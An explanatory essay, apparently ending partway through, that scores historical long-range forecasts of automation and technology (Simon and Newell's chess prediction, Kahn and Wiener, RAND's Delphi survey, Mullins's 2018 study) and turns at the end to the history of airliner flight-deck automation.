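# How accurate long-range forecasts of automation have been

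## What a forecast of automation claims, and how it is scored

A forecast of automation is a claim that machines will take over some piece of work from people, usually by a stated date. It is long-range if that date is ten or more years ahead. People have made such forecasts for more than a century, but the practice became an organised discipline only after the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by a US advisory body, dates its start to 1945, when a committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed future military technology for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began by advising the US Air Force, later developed the Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's earlier answers before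 each new round. Some recent forecasts come from superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

Engineers, economists, government departments and computer scientists have all made forecasts about automation with specific dates, and many of those dates have now passed. Forecasts that sound alike often concern different things, so checking them takes more than comparing dates.

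### Ability, use and effect

A capability forecast is a claim that a machine will be able to do a task by some date. A deployment forecast is a claim that machines will be in ordinary use for the task by some date. An effect forecast is a claim about what that use will change, such as jobs, crew sizes, costs or accidents.

Flying cars are a simple example of the gap between what technology can do and how widely people use it. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counts a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as realised, because somebody had built some by then. A forecast that they would be common by that date failed.

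Chess illustrates the difference between forecasting what a machine can do, whether people will use it, and what effect it will have. Suppose someone in the 1950s had made three forecasts: a computer would beat the world champion, players would routinely use computers, and people would give up chess once machines played it better. The first would have come true in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The second is harder to date because players took up different uses at different times. Three months after the match, in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan pointed out that players had already used computers for decades to store and look up games. He expected computers to become tutors as well, and within about ten years programs as strong as Deep Blue ran on ordinary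 personal computers. The third forecast would have been wrong, since people still play chess, as Seirawan expected.

Effect forecasts are the hardest of these to check. A trade may lose half its workers after a machine arrives, but attributing the loss to the machine requires knowing what would have happened without it. Mullins excluded causal forecasts, those of the form "because of X, Y will happen", as unverifiable. The National Research Council defines technology forecasting as the prediction of things like invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, which covers ability and use but not effects. Much of the systematic scoring of old forecasts therefore concerns whether a technology appeared, and provides less evidence about how it affected people's work.

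### Four questions to ask of any forecast

*Direction* is whether the change went the way the forecaster said, regardless of its date or size. *Timing* is how far the forecast date was from the actual one. *Completeness* covers both how much of the predicted change happened and how much of the actual change anyone had predicted. *Integration* is whether the forecaster anticipated the work of fitting a machine into a system of people, equipment, procedures, rules and liability.

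The claims within a forecast need to be scored separately because they differ so much in difficulty. The direction of change can be very easy to predict. Someone who said in 1958 that computers would get better at chess deserves very little credit, because the prediction carried very little risk.

Judging how completely a forecast came true requires a starting point as well as a target. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005. They reached 36%, which is 90% of the target, and Mullins calls the forecast partially realised. But if efficiency had been 30% when the forecast was made, the cells would have gained only six of the predicted ten percentage points. Long-range forecasts that predict a level can look more accurate than they should, because part of that level had already been reached when the forecast was made.

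### Measuring the timing

The signed timing error is a subtraction:

signed timing error = year of the event − year forecast

A positive error means that the forecast was too early, so it was optimistic about the speed of change. A negative error means that the event happened before the forecast date. If a forecaster names 1990 and the technology emerges in 1987, the error is −3 years.

An error of three years is bad for a forecast made four years ahead but very good for one made forty years ahead. The usual way to account for this is the 30% rule, which comes from Mullins's 2018 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. A forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, if a forecast made in 1990 names the year 2000, the event must happen between 1997 and 2003. A thirty-year forecast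 is allowed nine years each way. Mullins acknowledges that the 30% figure is subjective.

### Scoring the chess forecast of 1958

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were among the founders of artificial intelligence, made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The best known is that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within that time, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020).

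Simon and Newell had little evidence for their forecast. By their own account, several computers at the time had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. When Stewart (1994) asked in the *Omni* interview *Herbert A. Simon* how well their own program had played, Simon answered "Not well" and acknowledged that a pretty bright ten-year-old had beaten it. In the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess programmer recalls that the program had never played a tournament game.

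The forecast gave ten years from 1958, so the predicted date is 1968. The allowed error is 30 per cent of ten years, or three years, so the event had to occur between 1965 and 1971. It occurred in 1997, which gives a signed timing error of 1997 − 1968 = +29 years. The forecast therefore fails, with a delay nearly three times as long as the forecast period.

The score depends on conventions even in a case this simple. Simon gave the paper as a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and counting ten years from that date gives a due date of 1967 and an error of +30. Mullins reads "within the next ten years" as a range and measures the error from its midpoint, 1963, which gives +34. A window around 1968 also fits a deadline poorly. If a computer had won the title in 1962, an ordinary listener would have said that Simon and Newell were right, but 1962 lies outside the window. When a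 forecaster gives a range, Mullins avoids this problem by counting the forecast as a success if the event happens within it. The chess forecast fails under all of these conventions, but the choice can change a single error by five years, so anyone comparing two collections of forecasts should check that they were scored in the same way.

Later events confirm that the forecast for 1968 was far off. That year David Levy, an International Master (one rank below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, and programs began to beat some of the top players only in the late 1980s.

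Simon and Newell were right about the direction of progress. Chess programs improved steadily for decades and eventually surpassed people, but only partly by the method the two had in mind. Simon told Stewart that their early program used goals and a highly selective search in an attempt to find out how people play chess. Deep Blue worked differently. Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of its builders, credit its success to a single-chip chess search engine, massive parallelism, search extensions, a complex formula for evaluating positions and a database of grandmaster games. *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) puts the number of custom chips at 480.

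Simon did not fully concede the point. In their half of the 1997 article, Simon and Munakata noted that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since it played Kasparov the year before, enough to look ahead a fraction of a move further, yet grandmasters saw a qualitative change in its play. They attributed most of the improvement to chess knowledge. That is a fair argument about the last year of work, but it explains less about the thirty years before, and they agreed that Deep Blue's basic strategy was not meant to imitate a human.

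How complete the chess forecast was depends partly on how its wording is read. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but did not become champion, because the match was sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and his title was not at stake. Most people still treat the match as the predicted event. Scientific American describes Deep Blue as the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a six-game match, and EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* records that Deep Blue's builders shared the $100,000 Fredkin Prize that July. This reading seems sensible, since Simon and Newell were interested in strength of play. A strict scorer could still insist that no computer has ever held the title, and would then have to decide whether the proviso about the rules excuses the forecasters. The forecast does worse on how much of the outcome it covered, since it omits the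 databases, the tutoring programs, and the millions of people who would keep playing chess even though their phones could beat them.

That proviso is the forecast's only mention of integration. It was perceptive to allow that the people who run an institution may keep out a machine that is good enough for the job. But chess needs very little integration, because the board is small, the rules are fixed, and nobody gets hurt when the machine blunders. Simon and Munakata observed in 1997 that computers had reached the level of highly expert humans at chess but remained far behind people in complex everyday environments. Almost all of the 29 years were spent making the machine strong enough, and after that someone only had to arrange a match. The case is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to put a capable machine to work in a cockpit or a hospital.

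In 1998, when the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask for a reference, Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). His verdict is understandable for chess if forecasts are judged by direction. According to a recollection in the Chess Programming Wiki, he also said, whenever the subject came up, that such predictions were important for science because they galvanised the field. The National Research Council likewise holds that a forecast can be valuable for the decisions it leads to, whether or not it is accurate. This may well be true, but it is a reason to be more careful with the dates, because a forecaster who wants to galvanise people has an incentive to name an early one.

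### Forecasts with probabilities

Simon and Newell said flatly that the thing would happen. Many modern forecasters give a probability instead, and the standard way to mark those is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

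If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very poor. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25. Answering this way requires no knowledge, so a forecaster whose average score is worse than 0.25 would have done better to answer 50% every time.

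Scoring the chess forecast this way requires turning the word "will" into a number. If it means certainty, the forecast scores (1 − 0)² = 1. Mullins takes "will", "likely" and "probably" all to mean any probability above 60%, and at exactly 60% the score would be (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The two scores differ only because they rest on different guesses about what Simon meant, which is a good reason to have forecasters write down numbers.

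The Brier score and the timing error measure different faults in a forecast. For the question "by the end of 1968?", the outcome is 0 whether the machine won in 1969 or in 1997, so the Brier score does not measure how late the win was. But it could be calculated on the first day of 1969, while the timing error could not be calculated until the machine won 28 years later.

### When the event never comes

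If a forecast event never happens, the forecast has no timing error, because there is no actual year to compare with the predicted one. A scorer usually cannot tell whether an event will never happen or just hasn't happened yet. Once the predicted year has passed, the scorer can say only that the error, if the event does happen, will be at least the number of years since then.

Scorers may be tempted to set such forecasts aside and average the rest. Here are five invented forecasts, all dated 2000, as they would look to someone scoring them at the end of 2025.

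| Forecast | Year forecast | Year of event | Signed timing error | Success under the 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 2008 | −2 | yes |
| B | 2012 | 2012 | 0 | yes |
| C | 2015 | 2017 | +2 | yes |
| D | 2015 | not yet | none (at least +11 if it comes) | no |
| E | 2018 | not yet | none (at least +8 if it comes) | no |

The three forecasts whose events have happened have an average error of (−2 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 0, which makes the group look no more prone to optimism than to caution. That average leaves out D and E, whose events have not happened yet. If both events happened in 2026, D and E would have their smallest possible errors, and the average would be (−2 + 0 + 2 + 11 + 8) / 5 = +3.8 years. It would be higher if the events took longer, and undefined if either never happened.

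Leaving out forecasts that are overdue and still unrealised always makes the sample look less optimistic, because every one of them gave too early a date. Scoring sooner makes this bias worse. At the end of 2016 only A and B had happened, and their average error is −1, so this same optimistic group would have looked slightly too cautious.

Two measures avoid the problem. The median, the middle value when the errors are sorted, is +2 for the full five, however late D and E turn out to be. The success rate also avoids it if the scorer counts an unrealised forecast as a failure once its window has closed, as Mullins does, which gives three out of five here. Average timing errors do not avoid it, and in real data they can leave out many forecasts. In the 2018 study, they were calculated from 236 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis.

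The mathematician Richard Bellman thought Simon and Newell's predictions irresponsible. In his 1958 *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he jokingly offered would-be prophets a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." Following it would help a forecaster who is scored by average timing error. A single demonstration can disprove a claim that a machine will never do something, but a forecast that a machine will soon do it can be overdue for decades without affecting the average, because its timing error can't be calculated until the event happens.

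## Large collections of old technology forecasts, scored afterwards

Simon and Newell's chess forecast is famous partly because it missed by so much, so it is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters usually are. Several researchers have instead collected dozens or hundreds of forecasts from old books and reports and scored them all. In the harshest study, 14% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, while in the most generous the average score was 76%, or 89% by a looser measure. Much of the gap comes from what each researcher counted as a success, and much of the rest comes from which forecasts each one included.

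### *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), and Muehlhauser (2016) explains his method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

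Albright asked eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to mark each forecast independently. A mark of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain error, and 5 a prediction so odd that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average mark was 2 or lower. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. Two of the four forecasts with the worst marks were about human hibernation.

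This pass mark is so strict that a forecast could fail even if most of the judges believed it had come true. If five judges thought that it had come true (2) and three thought that it might still happen (3), the average would be 19/8, or about 2.4, and the forecast would fail. A few marks of 1 could make it pass, so the average mixes up whether the thing happened with how impressed the judges were.

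Accuracy also differed widely between fields. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Albright found about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, and less than about 50% in every other field. His explanation was that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could simply extend the trend.

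Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that responsible people saw a "great likelihood" of each innovation arriving before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers the possibility that they only thought most of the items likely, but he leans towards the reading that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. This is because they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities odds between 1:5 and 5:1 (probabilities of 17% to 83%), which implies that they put the items on the first list above 83%. If they had given each of the 100 a probability of 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, although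 that is hard to reconcile with a list of a hundred "very likely" innovations.

Mullins also scored *The Year 2000* and passed 12 of 32 forecasts, or 38%. The two samples differ, because Mullins included subjects such as population and the labour force, but the scoring rule also affects the result. Under the 30% rule, a forecast can fail because the event came too soon. According to Mullins's records, two of the book's labour-force forecasts for 2000 came true in 1968 and 1969, and both count as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the score to 14 of 32, or 44%, almost exactly Albright's figure.

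It isn't obvious which treatment is right. Marking a forecast wrong because the event came early seems harsh when the forecaster only set a deadline, as Simon and Newell did for chess. But if a forecaster names a level of employment for 2000 and the country passes it in 1969, the forecast badly underestimated growth and should be marked wrong.

### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, used a much more lenient scoring rule. They collected 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology for 2020, published between 1990 and 2000, from five sources: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, papers from an Army planning project, and a military adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), giving partial credit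 where they saw fit. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally took the prevailing score and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

Under Kott and Perconti's standard, a statement was entirely true if, by 2020, someone in the developed world had built the system and qualified it through tests, put it on sale, or used it in operations, even experimentally. They chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment in quantity, and they wanted to score the technology separately from the politics. The choice is sensible, but it means every statement was scored as a forecast of capability. Six of the eight judges who marked the forecast of an unmanned tank, gun or mortar gave it full marks, and seven of nine did so for a robotic ground vehicle used as a scout. Both forecasts could earn those marks even if no army had the machines in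 ordinary service.

The average mark was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also asked whether each statement pointed to an area where researchers had made significant advances and were still investing. At least 72 statements did, which is where the 89% comes from. This is some evidence about direction but almost none about dates, since a statement can pass even if nobody has yet managed to build the machine it describes. It also isn't independent evidence of foresight. Military planners read forecasts like these when they decide what to fund, so an area may be active partly because somebody forecast that it would be.

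Some of the statements were also very safe, such as the forecast that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. But Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available", which made some forecasts bolder than intended.

Accuracy differed by kind of technology, as Albright also found. Forecasts about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 if half-true statements count as valid, 0.035 if they don't). Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50. For automation, this suggests that forecasters have been better at predicting machines that gather and process information than machines that move around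 and do physical work.

Neither this study nor the others looked systematically for technologies that arrived without being forecast. Kott and Perconti regard this as a profound limitation, and for an army it plainly is, because an unforeseen weapon can be worse than a forecast weapon that never appears. These collections therefore can't show how much of the actual change anyone had predicted, which is half of the completeness question.

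### Two studies under the 30% rule

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and colleagues, 2013), a study done for the US Department of Defense, applied the 30% rule to about 300 forecasts. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those eleven or more years ahead. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computing and robotics did better than the rest.

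Mullins, one of the co-authors, then ran the larger 2018 study, which covered only forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The Open Philanthropy Project chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and Mullins's team dropped one that only quoted other people's forecasts. The remaining 16 contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess. The team verified 435 of them but lacked the time or reliable information to verify the rest. Only 22% of the verified forecasts required no interpretation, and 41% required a moderate amount or a lot.

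Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. Population forecasts succeeded most often (41%) and economic forecasts least often (18%). Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37%) succeeded.

Here are the main results for long-range forecasts side by side.

| Study | Forecasts | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Eight judges' average mark is 2 or better | about 45% |
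| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Event within the 30% window | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Event within the 30% window | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology for 2020 | System exists in tested form by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Kott and Perconti | The same 81 | Area is advancing and still attracts investment | 89% |

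The scoring rule can explain why Kott and Perconti's figures are so much higher than the others, but not why Mullins found 37% where Fye and colleagues had found 14%, since both used the same rule. The most likely reason is the choice of documents. Of the 65 forecasts Mullins took from two NASA reports, 34 were successes. Of the 61 from a RAND Corporation panel survey, only 10 or 11 were (the tables in the study differ). A collection with more forecasts from NASA and fewer from RAND would have produced a considerably higher rate, and neither mix is clearly more representative of forecasting in general.

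Mullins also found that forecasts made more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often (36%) as those made exactly ten years ahead (34%). But the 30% window widens with the length of the forecast, so a similar success rate means the longer forecasts missed by more years.

### Do experts do worse than trends?

The study's most quotable finding is that extending a trend works better than asking experts.

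| Method | Successes | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert panels | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

(Fifteen more forecasts used other methods, too few to judge.) The gap between quantitative trends and expert panels is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). But as the last column shows, almost all the expert forecasts came from a single document, the RAND survey, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one of the NASA reports. Comparing methods therefore largely means comparing documents, which also covered different subjects. RAND's panel had to predict whether there would be a base on the Moon, while much of the quantitative group concerned the growth of towns, which usually continues.

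Results also vary widely within a single method. The three documents that used quantitative trends scored 68%, 43% and 20%, a wider spread than the gap between quantitative trends and expert panels. Experts also made many of the trend forecasts. According to the notes in Mullins's database, people working on each technology wrote the forecasts in the highest-scoring of those three documents, NASA's *Outlook for Space*. The study therefore supports the plausible claim that engineers who extended trends in their own field did better than a panel that made broad guesses about many fields, but it isn't evidence that formulas beat experts.

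### Do forecasts beat guessing?

Mullins concludes that all seven methods were more accurate than an uninformed guess. To estimate how often a guess would succeed, Mullins assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest forecast (36 years) and the largest timing error left in the data (23 years). A ten-year forecast counts as a success if the event happens within three years of the predicted year. That window covers seven years, so a guess would succeed with probability 7/59, or 12%. The probability is 38% for a 36-year forecast and averages 21% over all lengths from 1 to 36 years.

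The study then tested whether any method had done so badly that a true success rate of 21% or more was implausible. None had, and Mullins concluded that they all beat guessing. But a method can pass this test without being better than a guess. Expert panels, for example, succeeded in 10 of 58 cases (17%) after the study removed extreme outliers, which is below the 21% for guessing.

Reversing the test gives a fairer result. The study's p-values imply that models, scenarios and both kinds of trend analysis beat the 21% guess rate by more than chance would explain, but that expert panels did not. An appendix gives a p-value of 0.04 for the panels on a slightly different count, 9 of 61, which would make them significantly worse than guessing. That appears to be a mistake, since a guess rate of 21% gives a p-value of about 0.15.

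The 21% baseline may be too high. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the guessing models in both this study and the earlier one unconvincing. One problem with this study's model is that it assumes every event happens at some point in the 59 years, when only 19 of the panels' 58 events had a recorded date. Someone guessing years at random for the same 58 events would have been right on about 21% of those 19, or four, while the panels were right on ten. Compared with this more realistic guesser, the experts look rather good at predicting dates, but many of the events they chose never happened.

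### Do forecasts err early and late equally?

Mullins also concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. The mean signed timing error, calculated from the figures for each method, is about −1 year, so events came slightly sooner than forecast on average. But that mean excludes 187 of the 423 forecasts (44%), which have no figure for timing error.

The published medians give a minimum count of forecasts that were too early once those 187 unrealised forecasts are included. The median error for quantitative trends was +1.75 years, so at least 26 of those 52 events came late, as did at least 4 more in the small group that combined several methods. Adding these 30 to the 187 unrealised forecasts gives 217 of 423, just over half. This is a minimum because it leaves out nearly all the late events in the other groups. Some unrealised forecasts are hard to classify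 as "too early" (one expected Japan's population to reach 133 million, and it peaked at about 128 million). Even so, the data don't support the claim that forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction.

The scoring of some forecasts that look too cautious is also doubtful. Mullins removed twelve outliers with errors of more than 23 years. In nine of them the event came before the forecast date, and in five of those nine it came before the forecast was made. One of the five was a robotics forecast that NASA made in 1975 for 1995, which the scorers dated to 1961. Another was RAND's forecast of a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, which they matched to the bazooka of 1942. The panel presumably meant something else, as Mullins's researchers suspected. A similar case stayed in the data. RAND's panel expected "personality-control drugs" by 1984, and the scorers dated them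 to 1961, the year France registered lithium, which gives an error of −23 years.

The average timing error in the RAND survey is badly misleading because it leaves out forecast events that have not happened. The average for expert forecasts is about −6 years, which would make the panel the most cautious group in the study. Some events did come well ahead of schedule, such as a worldwide satellite relay system, forecast for 1984 and achieved in 1969. But the same panel also expected a permanent lunar base, crewed flights past Mars, and laboratories in deep space by 1984, none of which has happened.

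### What RAND's panel expected of automation

Gordon and Helmer ran this survey as a Delphi exercise with 82 respondents, about half of them from outside RAND (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). Three of the forecasts for 1984 that Mullins scored concern automation directly, and all three failed.

| Forecast for 1984 | Direction | Signed timing error | Completeness, as Mullins's scorers marked it |
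|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated teaching machines in general use | Wrong at first: people had largely abandoned the idea by the late 1960s | none by 2016 (at least +33 if it comes) | Not realised at all |
| Automated libraries that find and reproduce material greatly aid research | Right | −13 (dated to 1971) | Almost realised |
| Automation reaches from many service operations to some management decisions | Right | none by 2015 (at least +32 if it comes) | Not realised at all |

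The judgements of direction here are based on the scorers' notes and on what has happened since. The other two columns depend heavily on how the scorers interpreted each forecast.

The library forecast was scored as a failure for being too cautious. The scorers dated its fulfilment to 1971 because networks holding bibliographic databases from several libraries existed by then. But the panel had forecast an effect, that such libraries would greatly aid research, and even in 1984 only a limited number of sites had access. Someone who waited until most researchers could search for and retrieve material by computer would choose a date in the 1990s, and the forecast would then fail for being too optimistic.

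The scorers judged the management forecast more harshly than its wording deserves. The panel spoke of "some types of decision making at the management level", but the scorers marked it as unrealised because machines were not making decisions at the top of companies in 2015. By then software had been setting airline fares and approving loans for years, decisions that managers used to make. The other half of the forecast was about service operations, and many people were using cash machines by 1984. The rating "not realised at all" seems wrong, although nobody could say exactly how much credit the forecast deserves.

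The scorers counted a teaching machine only if it could replace a human teacher in some capacity, and they found none in widespread use in 2016. A scorer today would have to decide whether the AI chat programs that many students use for help with their work qualify. If they do, the forecast was about forty years too early.

None of the three statements mentions integration, the work needed beyond building the machine. For teaching machines to come into general use, schools would have had to pay for them, teachers would have had to rearrange their lessons around them, and someone would have had to write the material. That work is at least part of the difference between a machine in a laboratory and one in general use. The need for it may also explain why this forecast failed so completely even though it was about computing, the field in which the forecasters in Albright's and Kott and Perconti's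 studies did best. Those forecasters were mostly predicting what the technology would do, while RAND's panel was predicting how schools would use it.

The panel's forecast for 2000 is even harder to score. The panel expected automation to advance from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as many, how widely people must use them, and whether a machine that beats people at one intellectual task, such as chess, has a high IQ. Deep Blue fulfilled that part of the forecast in 1997 if chess is enough, but no machine in 2000 came close to handling intellectual work in general.

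### How much the collections can prove

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study after reviewing the earlier ones, and he thought it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them. His first complaint is that the forecasts are vaguely worded. Another is that even a precise forecast may be hard to check decades later, because the right figures are missing or unreliable. For example, one forecast in Mullins's collection predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The scorers found two sources, but these gave substantially different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

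He also complains that the forecasters rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that record is poor if they claimed to be 90% sure of each one, but excellent if they claimed to be 50% sure. Kahn and Wiener are unusual in having left enough clues to tell how confident they were.

The collections also lack a baseline. Forecasters can reach a high success rate by choosing easy questions, and one of the successful NASA forecasts in Mullins's data was that spacecraft would send back more data between 1975 and 2000 than they had in 1974. Judging whether forecasters had any skill would require comparing their forecasts with what ordinary educated people would have said at the time, or with a straight line through the past figures, but almost nobody recorded either.

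A rare exception is a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), which Kott and Perconti summarise. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more only about one time in twenty. That is some evidence of skill at forecasting thirty years ahead, but it rests on only 18 forecasts about one subject.

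Muehlhauser adds that most of the forecasters had little reason to be careful, since nobody had planned to check their work. He also points out that none of the studies was designed to show why one method did better than another, which makes it hard to compare NASA and RAND.

These objections seriously weaken any claim that long-range forecasts are right X% of the time. They matter less for comparisons within a single study, where the same judges applied the same rule throughout. Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about physical technology in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's, which used different judges and rules and covered different decades. Forecasters may have asked easier questions about computers, but a difference found under such different methods is stronger evidence than any of the overall percentages.

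Admirers are especially likely to score forecasts leniently. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on 147 predictions. He counted 115 (78%) as correct and added 12 that were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. That allowance is reasonable for a forecast made twenty years ahead but generous for one made three years ahead. Even the 78% depends on someone's judgment that 115 loosely worded predictions came true. Kurzweil's specific predictions could be badly wrong, such as his 2001 claim that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year.

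The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) best answers Muehlhauser's objections. Tetlock asked experts to give probabilities for a fixed set of answers to each question, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so the success rate of a random guess was known in advance. Some forecasts were for ten or twenty-five years ahead, but few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the twenty-five-year ones had come due when the book appeared, so its "long-term" results mostly concern forecasts of three to five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than he had expected, since the book is often cited as showing that expert accuracy falls to the level of chance after five years. The questions were also about politics and economics, so the results are little evidence of whether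 an engineer can predict what a machine will be able to do.

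## The airliner flight deck: forecasts since the 1970s and what followed

Aviation has a long history of automation, and it is a better test of engineers' forecasts than most fields because regulators approve each new airliner before it carries passengers and investigators publish reports when one crashes. The crew on the flight deck, or cockpit, has shrunk from five people on some long-distance flights of the 1940s to two, and machines now do most of the steering. Forecasters predicted crew size and pilots' trouble with the new systems fairly well, but were bad at predicting which aircraft the industry would build.

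### The order in which automation arrived

The first automation on the flight deck was the autopilot, which Lawrence Sperry demonstrated in Paris in 1914. An autopilot measures the aircraft's attitude and heading, compares them with the values the pilot has set, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Automatic landing uses the same kind of feedback loop down to the ground. Two radio beams from the runway mark the correct direction and slope, and a radio altimeter measures height over the last few metres so that the system can raise the nose at the right moment. A British Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in June 1965.

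The jets of that period still had little automation by later standards. *Future Flight Decks* (Arbuckle, Abbott and colleagues, 1998), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, sorts airliner flight decks into three generations by capability. On the "classic" decks of the Boeing 707, the DC-10 and the early 747, the autopilot had only a few simple modes. Each dial generally showed one sensor's reading, and the crew had to notice when a reading went out of range.

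The first "glass cockpits", such as those of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, replaced some dials with screens and introduced the flight management computer. The crew types in the route, and the computer draws it on an electronic map and sends steering instructions to the autopilot. A central warning system ranks faults by how quickly the crew must act.

The second glass generation includes the Airbus A320, the Boeing 747-400 and the Boeing 777. Screens show all the main flight information, and some systems correct their own faults. The MD-11's fuel system, for example, can deal with certain failures itself and alerts the crew only if they need to act or the failure affects the aircraft's performance. The A320, which entered service in 1988, also has fly-by-wire controls, so a computer sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. This makes envelope protection possible.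 If the pilot pulls back hard enough to stall the wing, the computer limits the movement to keep the aircraft just short of the stall.

### What NASA expected in 1976

*Yesterday's view of today*, a 2018 column in the business aviation magazine BJT, discusses a 1977 summary of NASA's long-range outlook for aviation. It notes that the forecasters set 1995 as the target for a second-generation supersonic airliner but apparently left out avionics, the electronic systems that handle navigation, displays and automatic flight.

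He was right about the airliner, but the summary had misled him about avionics. NASA's *The Outlook for Aeronautics* (1976) said that a new air traffic control system would need modern avionics, that private aircraft would need cheaper and lighter equipment, and that NASA should study avionics for guiding aircraft through crowded airspace. It also recommended work on "active controls", in which sensors and electronics move the control surfaces to steady the aircraft or soften gusts. But it made no forecast about electronic cockpit displays or the size of the crew, the two most visible changes in the cockpit over the next twenty years.

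One of the columnist's excuses for the omission was that the first GPS satellite was still a dozen years away. But that satellite was launched in February 1978, and the early glass cockpits did not depend on GPS. Arbuckle and colleagues date the design of those cockpits to the late 1970s, so NASA's planners missed something that manufacturers were about to start work on.

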